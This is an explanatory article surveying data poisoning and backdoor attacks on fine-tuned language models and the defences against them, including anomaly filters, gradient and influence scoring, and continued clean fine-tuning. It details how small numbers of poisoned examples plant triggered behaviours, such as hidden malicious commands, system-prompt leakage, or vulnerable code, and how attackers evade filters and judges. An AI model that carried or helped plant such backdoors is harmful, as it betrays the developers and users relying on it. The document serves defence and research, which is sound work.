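# Defences against poisoned fine-tuning data in language models, and why they may fail for unlearning

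## Fine-tuning, poisoned data and where defences act

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. The problem predates large language models, but they have made it more pressing because the organisations that adapt them often train on examples written by others. Developers commonly defend against poisoning by filtering out suspicious examples before training, or by training the finished model further on data believed to be clean, in the hope that the planted behaviour fades. How much either defence can achieve depends on how fine-tuning works and which parts of the process an attacker can reach.

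### How fine-tuning works

A language model is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers first set the weights by pre-training the model on a very large body of general text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it for a shorter time on examples chosen for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the response the developer wants.

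For every token of the desired response, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to that token, given the prompt and the response so far. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds a loss of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The program then computes the gradient, the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and takes a small step the other way:

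new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Fine-tuning usually averages the gradient over a batch of examples, perhaps 32, before each step. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. The procedure doesn't check whether the model should learn from an example, so a poisoned example changes the weights through the same process as a clean one.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Most weights sit in large matrices. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only B, which is tall and narrow, and A, which is short and wide. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows (a "rank" of 8), they hold 65,536 numbers between them, about 0.4% as many. Tuning therefore takes fewer computing resources, and people can share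 the correction as a small separate file. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey the attacks and defences in this area in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, and count both methods as fine-tuning.

### What poisoning can aim at

An attacker may just want to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pre-trained models on text with increasing shares of corrupted tokens and measured how badly they predicted clean text (their perplexity). The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. This general degradation at least shows up in ordinary testing.

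A targeted error is harder to notice. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) mixed 10 poisoned examples into 1,000 clean ones to make the tuned model include a chosen item, such as the name of a country, in one kind of writing task. When the task was to write a poem from a title, 11 of 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) included the item in more than 70% of their outputs under the most effective configuration. On other tasks the item appeared less than 0.5% of the time on average, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point.

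Most research concerns a third aim, planting a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a certain cue, called the trigger. Suppose a company tunes a model on thousands of English questions and answers, and someone slips in a few dozen pairs in which the question ends with an odd phrase and the answer is in German. The tuned model still answers in English unless a question contains the phrase, in which case it answers in German. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. Li and colleagues list other kinds of trigger, such as long text templates, topics and cues that carry over from one language to another. A tester who does not happen to include the trigger, whatever its form, sees a normal model.

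### Who is in a position to poison

Organisations commonly collect fine-tuning data through crowdsourcing or from open-source communities, and Li and colleagues note that attackers can exploit the difficulty of vetting it. Others buy data from vendors or download it. The Hugging Face repository alone hosts more than 100,000 public datasets, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025). Paid contractors also write examples, and an attacker could get hired as one, though researchers have studied the practicality of this much less than that of tampering with the public web. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a price of about $60 for using web tampering to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images.

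A malicious supplier of the base model is a different kind of adversary from a contributor of data. Fendley and colleagues call an attack model poisoning when the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model, and data poisoning when the victim does the training. A data contributor controls a small part of the dataset and has to stay inconspicuous, so most studies assume that 5% or less of the data is poisoned. A malicious model builder has no such limit and could poison the entire training set, as *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A defence that works against a contributor may therefore fail against a supplier. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, treat both poisoned datasets and poisoned model files as ways to compromise coding agents. A developer who starts from a poisoned model cannot remove the backdoor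 already in its weights by being careful with the fine-tuning data.

### A count, not a percentage

Until recently, researchers mostly described an attacker's strength as a percentage of the training data, which implies that larger datasets are safer because the attacker has to supply more poisoned text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), largely from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by pre-training 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every model size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

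One hundred poisoned documents were too few to compromise the models, but 250 were enough at every model size tested, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Each dataset held poisoned examples, an equal number of harmful questions with proper refusals, and harmless material. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples again barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They then gave GPT-3.5-turbo the backdoor that switches its output to German, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all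 three sizes, the backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The learning rate mattered more than dataset size. When they cut its multiplier from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

They also fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo runs. With n examples in total, β of them poisoned,

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving this formula for β shows that the required number of poisoned examples grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples requires about five more poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same range, so this one is better read as a description of how flat the relationship is than as a law.

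The defender's work grows with the dataset even though the attacker's stays the same. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, 90 poisoned ones make up 9%, and a reviewer who reads 500 examples at random will see about 45 of them. In a dataset of 100,000, the same 90 make up 0.09%, and the reviewer has roughly a 64% chance of seeing none. Similarly, a vendor's guarantee that 99.9% of the data is clean allows only one poisoned example in 1,000, but it allows 100 in 100,000, which is more than the attack needed in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiment.

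The number of poisoned examples needed varies between attacks, however. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained software agents to add a hidden, malicious command to their legitimate ones. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, planted a preference for German using training examples that contained no German. Both attacks needed far more poisoned data than the simple switch of language did.

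| Planted behaviour | Model and stage | Poisoned examples | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen item in one kind of task, no trigger | 12 models, fine-tuning | 10 among 1,000 clean ones | Sun and colleagues |
| Answers in German | GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuning | 50 to 90 for 80% success | Souly and colleagues |
| Gibberish | 600 million to 13 billion parameters, pre-training | 250 (100 failed) | Souly and colleagues |
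| Answers in German, learned from lists of numbers | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning | about 500, with 100,000 clean ones | Clarke and colleagues |
| Hidden extra command | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | none worked below 750; common from about 1,000 | Pallakonda and colleagues |

The agent experiment is a good independent check because Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. Below 750 poisoned examples, no backdoor took hold, even when poison made up nearly half of the data. Close to that threshold, the outcome depended on chance. In one setting, four runs that differed only in random seed had almost identical training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The proportion of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Once they outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also misbehaved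 without the trigger, which makes them easy to catch.

Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, in reply to prompts that all contained the same first name. A second copy of the model, tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists, written without the German instruction for users with other names or none, the tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name. Their explanation is that the task and the name always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training on those alone doesn't tie the behaviour to the name in particular, whereas the ordinary lists show the same task without the name. Replacing the ordinary lists with general instruction data brought the rate back to zero. The effect appeared with LoRA at every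 rank tried and also with full fine-tuning, although in most of the full runs it vanished again in later epochs. The models were small and the set-up was contrived, and Souly and colleagues found that dilution made little difference either way. Still, a larger clean dataset is not a reliable defence in itself.

### Where a defence can act

Before training, the defender needs the examples and a way to tell which are suspicious. An anomaly filter scores each example for how unusual it is and drops the highest-scoring ones. This is the only stage at which the poison can be kept out altogether, and filtering here suits a developer who receives data from strangers. It does nothing about a poisoned base model. The experiments with number lists also suggest that checking one supplier's batch in isolation can miss poison, since those 5,000 lists looked harmless and had no effect until they were combined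 with other data.

To defend a model during training, the defender needs control over the training procedure, such as the learning rate, the loss, or any limit on how far the weights may move. Even small changes to the procedure can matter. Sun and colleagues normally computed the loss only on the response, and attack success fell substantially when they also computed it on the prompt. The company that runs a fine-tuning service can make such changes, but a customer who uploads a file can usually make few of them.

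After training, a defender's options depend on their access to the model. Continued fine-tuning requires permission to update the weights and a supply of clean data. Microsoft's scanner requires the model files but no knowledge of the trigger. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), it extracts text the model has memorised and ranks fragments of it as possible triggers. It works best on backdoors with a fixed output. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that needs even less access and uses only the commands an agent issues and the conversation around them. In their test, it caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, but all the malicious commands were the same.

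Some defences also rely on a small set of known harmful examples and assume that these match what the attacker planted. Li and colleagues warn that if the examples do not match, the defence may fail or even backfire. In their experiments, defences built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

Researchers judge a defence by the attack success rate and the model's ordinary performance. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour. For a targeted error, which has no trigger, it is the share of outputs on the targeted task that contain the error. Ordinary performance is the quality of the model's answers to everything else. A defence has to lower the attack success rate while leaving ordinary performance roughly unchanged, because damaging the model badly enough would also remove a backdoor.

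Performance on ordinary requests is almost no guide to whether a model has a backdoor. One of the poisoned agents issued its hidden command on 99.7% of triggered requests, yet on normal requests it chose the right command 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an otherwise identical agent tuned on clean data. Measuring the poison's effect on ordinary performance requires this comparison with a clean model, because fine-tuning alone can lower scores. In one of the tests by Souly and colleagues, Llama's score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75% after poisoned fine-tuning, but to 50% after fine-tuning without any poison. Researchers can calculate the attack success rate because they planted the trigger, but a developer with a suspect model doesn't know the trigger and so can't.

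Unlearning means updating a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. The data to be removed, called the forget set, may come from an outsider who requests a deletion, which gives an attacker another way to feed examples into a model.

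## How filters look for poisoned training examples

Anomaly filters score each training example by the model's loss on it, its wording, another model's rating of it, the activations it produces in the network, or its gradient. A score can only separate poisoned examples from clean ones if they differ in what it measures, and an attacker who knows which score is used can try to remove that difference.

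### Reading a filter's error rates

Recall is the share of poisoned examples that a filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. Many papers combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which reaches 100% only if both do.

Because poisoned examples are usually rare, a filter with good error rates can still have poor precision. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, a filter with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate flags 225 poisoned examples and 1,995 clean ones. Only about 10% of the flagged examples are poisoned, and 25 poisoned examples stay in the training data.

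If the developer drops every flagged example, they lose 2% of the clean data, which is usually acceptable with a large dataset. The clean examples lost, however, will be ones that are unusual for innocent reasons. If the developer reviews the flagged examples by hand instead, they have to read about nine clean ones for every poisoned one. The filter misses 25 poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 to plant their backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, so it would probably have stopped that attack. An attacker who expects the filter can send more, though. To get 90 examples through, they would have to supply 900 if the filter has 90% recall, but only 180 if it has 50% recall.

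### Loss

The cheapest score is the loss, which the training program computes anyway. For a prompt x and a response of T tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss of one example is

loss = −(1/T) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

High-loss removal trains a model on all the data, computes the loss on each example and drops the examples with the highest losses. The idea is that the model fits the majority pattern, so a few examples that contradict it should keep a high loss. The method needs no extra model or clean data, which is partly why researchers have also tried it on forget sets.

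An early test of filters on language models went badly. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, used preference data, in which each record holds a prompt and two responses, one marked as better, and training makes the model favour the marked responses. They took a public set of 42,537 such records from Anthropic, swapped the marks on 5% of them and added a trigger to those prompts, so that the tuned model would give harmful answers when the trigger appeared. They chose the records to poison at random, by the direction of their gradients, or by picking those where a cleanly trained model most strongly favoured the better response.

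Dropping the 10% of records with the highest loss missed most of the poison, regardless of how the poison was chosen. Dropping low-loss records instead removed about 60% of the poison chosen by the clean model's preference, but little of the poison chosen in other ways.

The low-loss result suggests why removing high-loss examples fails. A backdoor follows a consistent rule, and a model that has learned it can predict the poisoned examples easily. By the end of training, these examples may have a lower loss than difficult clean ones. A defender could compute the loss earlier, or with a model that has never seen the data, but then difficult or badly written clean examples would also have a high loss.

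### Unusual text

Other filters examine the text without using the model being trained. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, usually computed with a separate language model, and it is high when the text is hard to predict. The tool ONION deletes each word of a text separately and checks how far the perplexity falls. If the text becomes much more predictable without a word, ONION treats that word as a possible trigger and removes it. ONION cleans prompts when people use the model and doesn't filter training data, but its results show how well perplexity reveals triggers.

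In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ONION on four question-answering datasets and got uneven results. On one dataset, it cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 84.6% to 5.9%. On the other three, the same kind of trigger still worked more than 91% of the time. When the trigger was a writing style spread over the whole prompt, the attack success rate stayed above 92% on all four datasets. ONION also damaged ordinary prompts, and on one dataset accuracy on those prompts fell from about 75% to between 57% and 59%.

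*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input rather than by unusual words. Language models encode the position of every token so that they can tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so a model can learn to behave differently once an input is long enough. With 90 poisoned examples, the attack success rate averaged 91.43%. ONION at its strictest setting reduced the success rate from 100% to 90.5%, and only because deleting words made some inputs too short to trigger the backdoor.

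Other kinds of defence didn't do much better. A scanner that searches a finished model for suspicious outputs found nothing. Another method, which mixes each input with unrelated text and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously stable, worked only when the added text made the input long enough. Wen and colleagues also trained a model to reveal its system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions) on long inputs, then fine-tuned it on an unrelated news-classification task. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, while accuracy on the new task was normal.

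Wen and colleagues argue that statistical filtering of the training data would largely fail too, but they did not test this. Although their poisoned inputs look ordinary, a filter that compares prompts with responses might catch them. In the basic attack, every long input has the same label, whether or not it is correct, and in the system-prompt attack, the response recites confidential instructions. Wen and colleagues accept that the backdoor is detectable in principle, since a defender who thinks to test input length can vary it and watch for sudden changes in behaviour.

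In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) ran filters on training data that mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones from a mathematics dataset. The poison made the tuned model more likely to repeat other contributors' questions. Qwen2.5-14B reproduced 8.44% of them almost word for word, compared with 2.38% when the data was clean.

The tests covered three detectors built for text. CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text and scores how poorly an example matches them. DATE trains a network on exercises made from the text itself. SIK turns each text into a numerical summary and looks for summaries that are isolated from the rest. Each detector ran on the instructions alone, the responses alone and the two together, which made nine configurations, with a cutoff that flagged 2% of the examples. A tenth configuration used a language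 model as a judge.

Five of the ten configurations caught no poison. The best, CVDD on responses, had a recall of 38.8% and a precision of 36.9% (F1 0.378). Flagging 2% of responses at random would catch about 2% of the poison, so CVDD did detect a difference between poisoned and clean responses. Still, an attacker who needed 90 poisoned examples to get past it would have to send only about 147. DATE had a recall of 40% on instructions, but only 2% of the instructions it flagged were poisoned. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicates before scoring, and their figures imply that this left about five distinct poisoned instructions, of which DATE caught two.

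The detectors had few signs of poisoning to find, because each poisoned example was fluent, harmless on its own and relevant to the dataset's subject. The harm came from an association that the model learned from the examples as a group.

### A language model as judge

A filter can use a judge model to answer questions about each example. The judge can detect a response that doesn't fit its prompt, even when both are well written. Furukawa and Oprea had theirs assess whether each example suited the task, answered the question, was safe, protected private information and respected safeguards. It flagged 4.1% of the poisoned examples. Of all the examples it flagged, 1.7% were poisoned, slightly less than the poisoned share of the whole mixture, so it did no better than chance.

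In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a judge that, unlike the previous one, knew what the attack was. They instructed a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to write short answers to general prompts from a dataset of 52,000. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, or in which the judge found any favour towards it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. Models tuned on them still named the target as their favourite far more often than models tuned on clean data.

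In the hardest test for the attack, the defender told the judge the target, the method and which model had written the data, and gave it examples of overtly biased answers. Removing the training examples it flagged did not reliably stop the attack, and neither did having another model paraphrase every answer. The poison survived all 11 defences that Draganov and colleagues applied to the data, though one was a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. The judge and a filter based on word frequencies did stop more conventional attacks, so poor design alone does not explain why they failed here.

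A further result suggests that each example contains little evidence of poisoning. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled data to sort examples into five classes, one clean and four poisoned with different targets. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A bias this faint in each answer can still add up over thousands of answers.

However, the set-up favoured the attacker. By default, every example in the dataset was poisoned, so whatever a filter removed, the rest was still poisoned. A method that looks for a suspicious minority cannot succeed on such data. Draganov and colleagues also found that the attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number, unlike in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.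 Someone who contributes 1% of a dataset would therefore probably achieve little with this attack, and a developer could weaken it by adding clean data.

### Outliers in internal activations

As a network processes an example, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that represents the input. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) introduced a filter based on activations for image classifiers. The activations of a trained classifier separated poisoned images from clean ones, while direct comparison of the raw images did not. The suggested reason is that the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label, so training strengthens any internal feature that responds to it.

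The filter first trains a model on the suspect data. For each label, it collects the activations h of all the examples with that label and subtracts their average h̄. It then finds the direction v₁ in which the results vary most (the top singular vector). In the form that *SCRUB-FL* (2026) gives, the score of example j is

sⱼ = (hⱼ − h̄)ᵀ v₁

Each example's score is its distance from the average along v₁. If the poisoned examples share a feature that the clean ones lack, their scores cluster at one end of the range, and the filter drops the examples with extreme scores.

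The method works only if the poison accounts for much of the variation in the data, which is hard when there is little poison. If a share ε of the examples sits a distance Δ away from the rest, this adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance in that direction. If the poison has to add one unit of variance to stand out, the distance must be about 4.6 units at a 5% share, 10 at 1%, and 20 at the 0.25% of the earlier example. Yet small shares can be enough for an attacker. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on models of program code that succeeded every time with 1% of the data poisoned.

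The method can also fail on language models. When Pathmanathan and colleagues applied it to Mistral 7B, the poisoned records did not separate from the clean ones in either of the last two layers, even when they made up 5% of the data and the backdoor worked. With an image classifier, the filter can examine each label's images separately. Free-form responses have no labels, so the filter has to treat the data as one group, and the largest variation in that group may reflect topic, length or format rather than poisoning.

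Draganov and colleagues also used spectral signatures and three related filters, but took the representations from a separate text-embedding model. That model had never trained on the poison, so training had not strengthened the poisoned feature in the way the 2018 explanation requires.

Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *DUP*, got better results by using clean examples as a reference. They measure how far an input's activations f lie from the clean average c, relative to how much clean activations normally vary:

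distance = √((f − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − c))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean activations, so a deviation adds more to the distance in directions where clean activations hardly vary. The method combines this distance with a second score, which is high when activations change in similar directions from one layer to the next.

Hu and colleagues measure success by the probability that a randomly chosen input with the trigger scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is chance. An older distance-based detector scored 91.0% on BERT, a small model from 2018, but only 62.2% on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and the same rare-word backdoor. The combined score reached 94.4% on the Llama model, but at the chosen cutoff it still missed 32% of the inputs with the trigger. The tests covered only text classification, with 20% of the training data poisoned. The detector screens inputs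 to a finished model, and applying it to training data would require a trusted set of clean examples.

### The shape of an example's gradient

A training example's gradient shows how the example would change the model, which is more useful to a defender than the example's wording. Pathmanathan and colleagues grouped their preference records by gradient, expecting the poisoned records to form separate clusters. Only a few clusters were mostly poison, and each held one to five records, too few to matter.

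GradSentry, the filter that Zhao and colleagues propose, doesn't compare examples with each other. It looks at how the gradient of a single example is spread out. The program uses the model's last weight matrix, which turns the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For a response of T tokens, the gradient of this matrix is

G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

At position t, pₜ lists the model's predicted probabilities, eₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, and hₜ holds the activations. Each token adds one simple pattern to G, and the pattern is stronger when the model's prediction was worse.

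Singular value decomposition then splits G into independent directions with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on. GradSentry keeps the 16 largest, divides each by their sum to get shares qⱼ, and computes the spectral entropy:

entropy = −(Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ) / log 16

The result is close to 0 when one direction dominates and equals 1 when all are equally strong. With four directions, strengths of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.51, while 3, 3, 2 and 2 give 0.99. The program treats high entropy as suspicious. Zhao and colleagues reason that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model has already learned, whereas a poisoned one has to teach both the task and the link between trigger and response, which spreads the gradient over more directions. The program sets the cutoff at the low point between the two peaks in the distribution of scores. If it can't find two peaks, it uses 0.7.

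They tested the filter on Llama-2-7B with the same four question-answering datasets, which have between 3,401 and 5,000 training examples. They poisoned 10% of each dataset, using four kinds of trigger. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and no backdoor remained. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the four datasets.

| Trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with ONION | Attack success with GradSentry | GradSentry recall | GradSentry F1 |
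|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 84.6–99.5% | 5.9–96.4% | 0% | 100% | 71.5–99.8% |
| A fixed sentence | 49.8–99.0% | 1.1–96.8% | 0% | 100% | 73.4–99.9% |
| Words in several parts of the prompt | 91.4–95.9% | 1.5–93.0% | 0% | 100% | 69.7–99.9% |
| A writing style | 99.0–99.5% | 92.6–99.3% | 0% | 100% | 71.1–99.9% |

The low F1 values all come from one dataset, WebQA, where many clean examples also have high entropy. With a recall of 100%, an F1 of 69.7% means a precision of about 54%, so the filter removed nearly as many clean examples as poisoned ones. When WebQA contained no poison, the filter still removed 10.6% of it, compared with less than 1% of each other dataset.

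The filter's recall stayed at 100% when Zhao and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the data from 1% to 90%, while two filters that group similar examples together fell to an F1 of 50% or less once most of the data was poisoned. Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, or roughly half an hour to an hour and a half for 100,000 examples. Poisoned examples again had higher entropy on six other models, but a fixed cutoff would work badly because the best cutoff ranged from about 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral to about 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia.

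The evidence is limited because every attack taught the model to answer normally and then add a malicious link. The clean answers in such datasets are often only a few words long, so G is the sum of a few patterns. A link adds a string of tokens that the model gives low probability, and each adds its own pattern to G. This could raise the entropy even without a trigger. GradSentry may therefore be detecting unexpected additions to short answers rather than backdoors in general. It might do much worse on a length-triggered backdoor whose only output is a one-word label.

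Zhao and colleagues tried to evade their own filter by padding the prompts with ordinary sentences and keeping more of the genuine answer before the link. Recall stayed at 100%. They attribute this partly to the link, because it dominates the gradient whatever text surrounds it. They did not test an attacker who writes poisoned examples to have low entropy, and they limit their claim of robustness accordingly.

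### Estimated influence

If a developer has already seen a model produce a bad output, they can ask which training examples made it more likely. Retraining the model without each example in turn would answer the question, but at an enormous cost. An influence function estimates the answer from a single trained model:

influence = −∇L(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

Here ∇L(example) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, ∇L(output) is the gradient of the loss on the output in question, and H is the Hessian, the matrix describing how the training loss curves as the weights change. Giving the example slightly more emphasis in training would shift the final weights by an amount proportional to −H⁻¹∇L(example). Multiplying this shift by the output's gradient gives the change in the output's loss. A negative result means the example made the output more likely. For a large model, H is far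 too big to invert, so practical methods approximate it.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) applies this idea in a filter for models that summarise documents. The attacks it studies have no trigger. The poisoned summaries reverse a document's sentiment, add toxic language, change a fact or introduce a demographic bias, and a model tuned on them does the same to ordinary documents. The filter estimates the influence of every training example on 1,000 clean documents and their summaries, so it can run before anyone has seen a bad output. It keeps the 20% of examples with the largest effect in either direction, on the theory that poison must have a large effect to work. It then checks these candidates for the four kinds of manipulation, for example by comparing the sentiment of each summary with that of its document, and flags any that fail a check.

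When 10% of the data was poisoned, the list of candidates contained 71% to 86% of the poison across nine models and six datasets, depending on the model and the attack. Thota and Nilizadeh summarise the precision after the checks as 92.6%, but report 89.2% for standard attacks at this level of poisoning. They also report recall of 84% to 94%. This can't be a share of all the poison, because it is higher than the share that reached the list. If it is a share of the poison on the list, the whole procedure found about 60% to 80% of all the poison.

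They then trained the model in reverse on the flagged examples, raising its loss on them to undo what it had learned. On average, this removed 85.3% of the poisoned behaviour and barely affected the quality of ordinary summaries. Deleting the flagged examples and retraining from scratch removed all of it, but took 18 minutes, compared with 14 for reverse training. For the larger models, they estimated that retraining would take several hours and reverse training about 8 minutes.

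An attacker can exploit both steps of the filter. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the poison evenly over high, medium and low influence, recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. The checks covered only the four manipulations that the researchers had planted, so poison with a different aim might pass all of them. The filter also needs clean documents to measure influence on. Thota and Nilizadeh suggest that a developer without any could use low-influence training examples, but an attacker who had made the poison low in influence would also have contaminated this reference set.

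### Why the results disagree

GradSentry had a recall of 100%, while half of the configurations that Furukawa and Oprea tried had a recall of zero. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies used very different poison. Every poisoned response in the GradSentry tests contained a malicious link, while Furukawa and Oprea's poisoned mathematics examples contained nothing wrong. Neither study ran its filters on the other's data, so we can't tell from them whether a gradient-based filter would find the mathematics poison, or whether CVDD would have found the links just as easily.

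The filters also used different amounts of information about the attack. Thota and Nilizadeh's checks looked for the specific manipulations in the data, while Furukawa and Oprea's judge used only general questions. Knowledge of the attack seems to help when a single example shows the bad behaviour, as a toxic summary does. It helped much less against the faint preferences in *Phantom Transfer*, where even a judge given a full description of the attack missed too much of the poison.

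Finally, the poisoned share of the data varied from 1% to 100%, and precision depends heavily on this share. Taken at face value, the 89.2% precision and 90.4% recall of Thota and Nilizadeh's filter imply a false-positive rate of about 1.2% when 10% of the data is poisoned. With 250 poisoned examples in 100,000, the same error rates would give a precision of about 16%.

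## Continued fine-tuning on clean data

A developer whose filter may have missed some poison, or whose base model may already contain a backdoor, can fine-tune the model further on data they trust. They don't need to know the trigger, and many developers already do this to adapt a model to their own task. In tests, further fine-tuning has considerably weakened most simple backdoors, but it often leaves part of the behaviour in place, and an attacker can plant a backdoor that hardly fades.

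### Why a backdoor might fade

A neural network that learns one task and then trains on another often gets much worse at the first. Researchers have studied this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. It occurs because both tasks depend on the same weights, and training on the second changes those weights without preserving performance on the first. Developers normally try to prevent forgetting, but continued fine-tuning relies on it as a defence.

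However, a backdoor differs somewhat from an ordinary task. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that it links a rare cue to an action and leaves normal behaviour alone. Training on normal inputs may therefore never conflict with it.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, work out when a conflict arises. Let the backdoor loss be the model's loss on triggered inputs paired with the attacker's response, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. One step of clean fine-tuning moves the weights against the clean gradient. To a first approximation, this changes the backdoor loss as follows:

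new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − learning rate × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, the learning rate is 0.01 and the clean gradient is (3, 0). If the backdoor gradient is (−2, 1), the inner product is −6, so the backdoor loss rises by 0.06 and the backdoor weakens. If the backdoor gradient is (2, 1), the inner product is 6, and the same clean step strengthens the backdoor. If it is (0, 1), the inner product is zero and the backdoor stays as it was, because it depends only on a weight that the clean data doesn't change.

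Clean data that never contains the trigger can easily produce an inner product close to zero. The clearest example is the embedding table, where the model looks up a list of numbers for each input token. If a token never appears in the clean data, its row receives no gradient from the lookup and largely keeps its values from the poisoned training.

Something similar can happen deeper in the network. Suppose a layer multiplies its activations by a weight matrix W, and the trigger adds a vector u to those activations. The trigger then contributes Wu to the layer's output. A clean token with activations h changes W by −η δ hᵀ, where η is the learning rate and δ is the gradient at the layer's output. The trigger's contribution changes by

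change in Wu = −η δ (hᵀu)

If the clean activations have no component in the direction of u, hᵀu is zero and this layer's response to the trigger stays the same, however many clean examples the developer uses. In a real model, clean activations usually have some component along u, so clean training disturbs the backdoor slightly. This component tends to be larger if the clean data resembles the inputs in which the trigger appears.

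Further epochs on the clean data also change little once the model predicts the clean responses well, because δ approaches zero. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including those that the clean data doesn't affect. But with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.01, 3,000 steps shrink a weight by only about 0.06%.

### What clean training does to ordinary backdoors

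In an influential early study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave language models backdoors, one of which made them insert vulnerabilities into code, and then applied the standard safety training of the time. According to Huang and colleagues, some of these behaviours persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which rewards good attempts at tasks) and adversarial training (which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour). Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise the trigger better instead of removing the backdoor. Researchers have since found in experiments that ordinary clean fine-tuning can greatly weaken a backdoor, and have begun to explain why some backdoors last longer than others.

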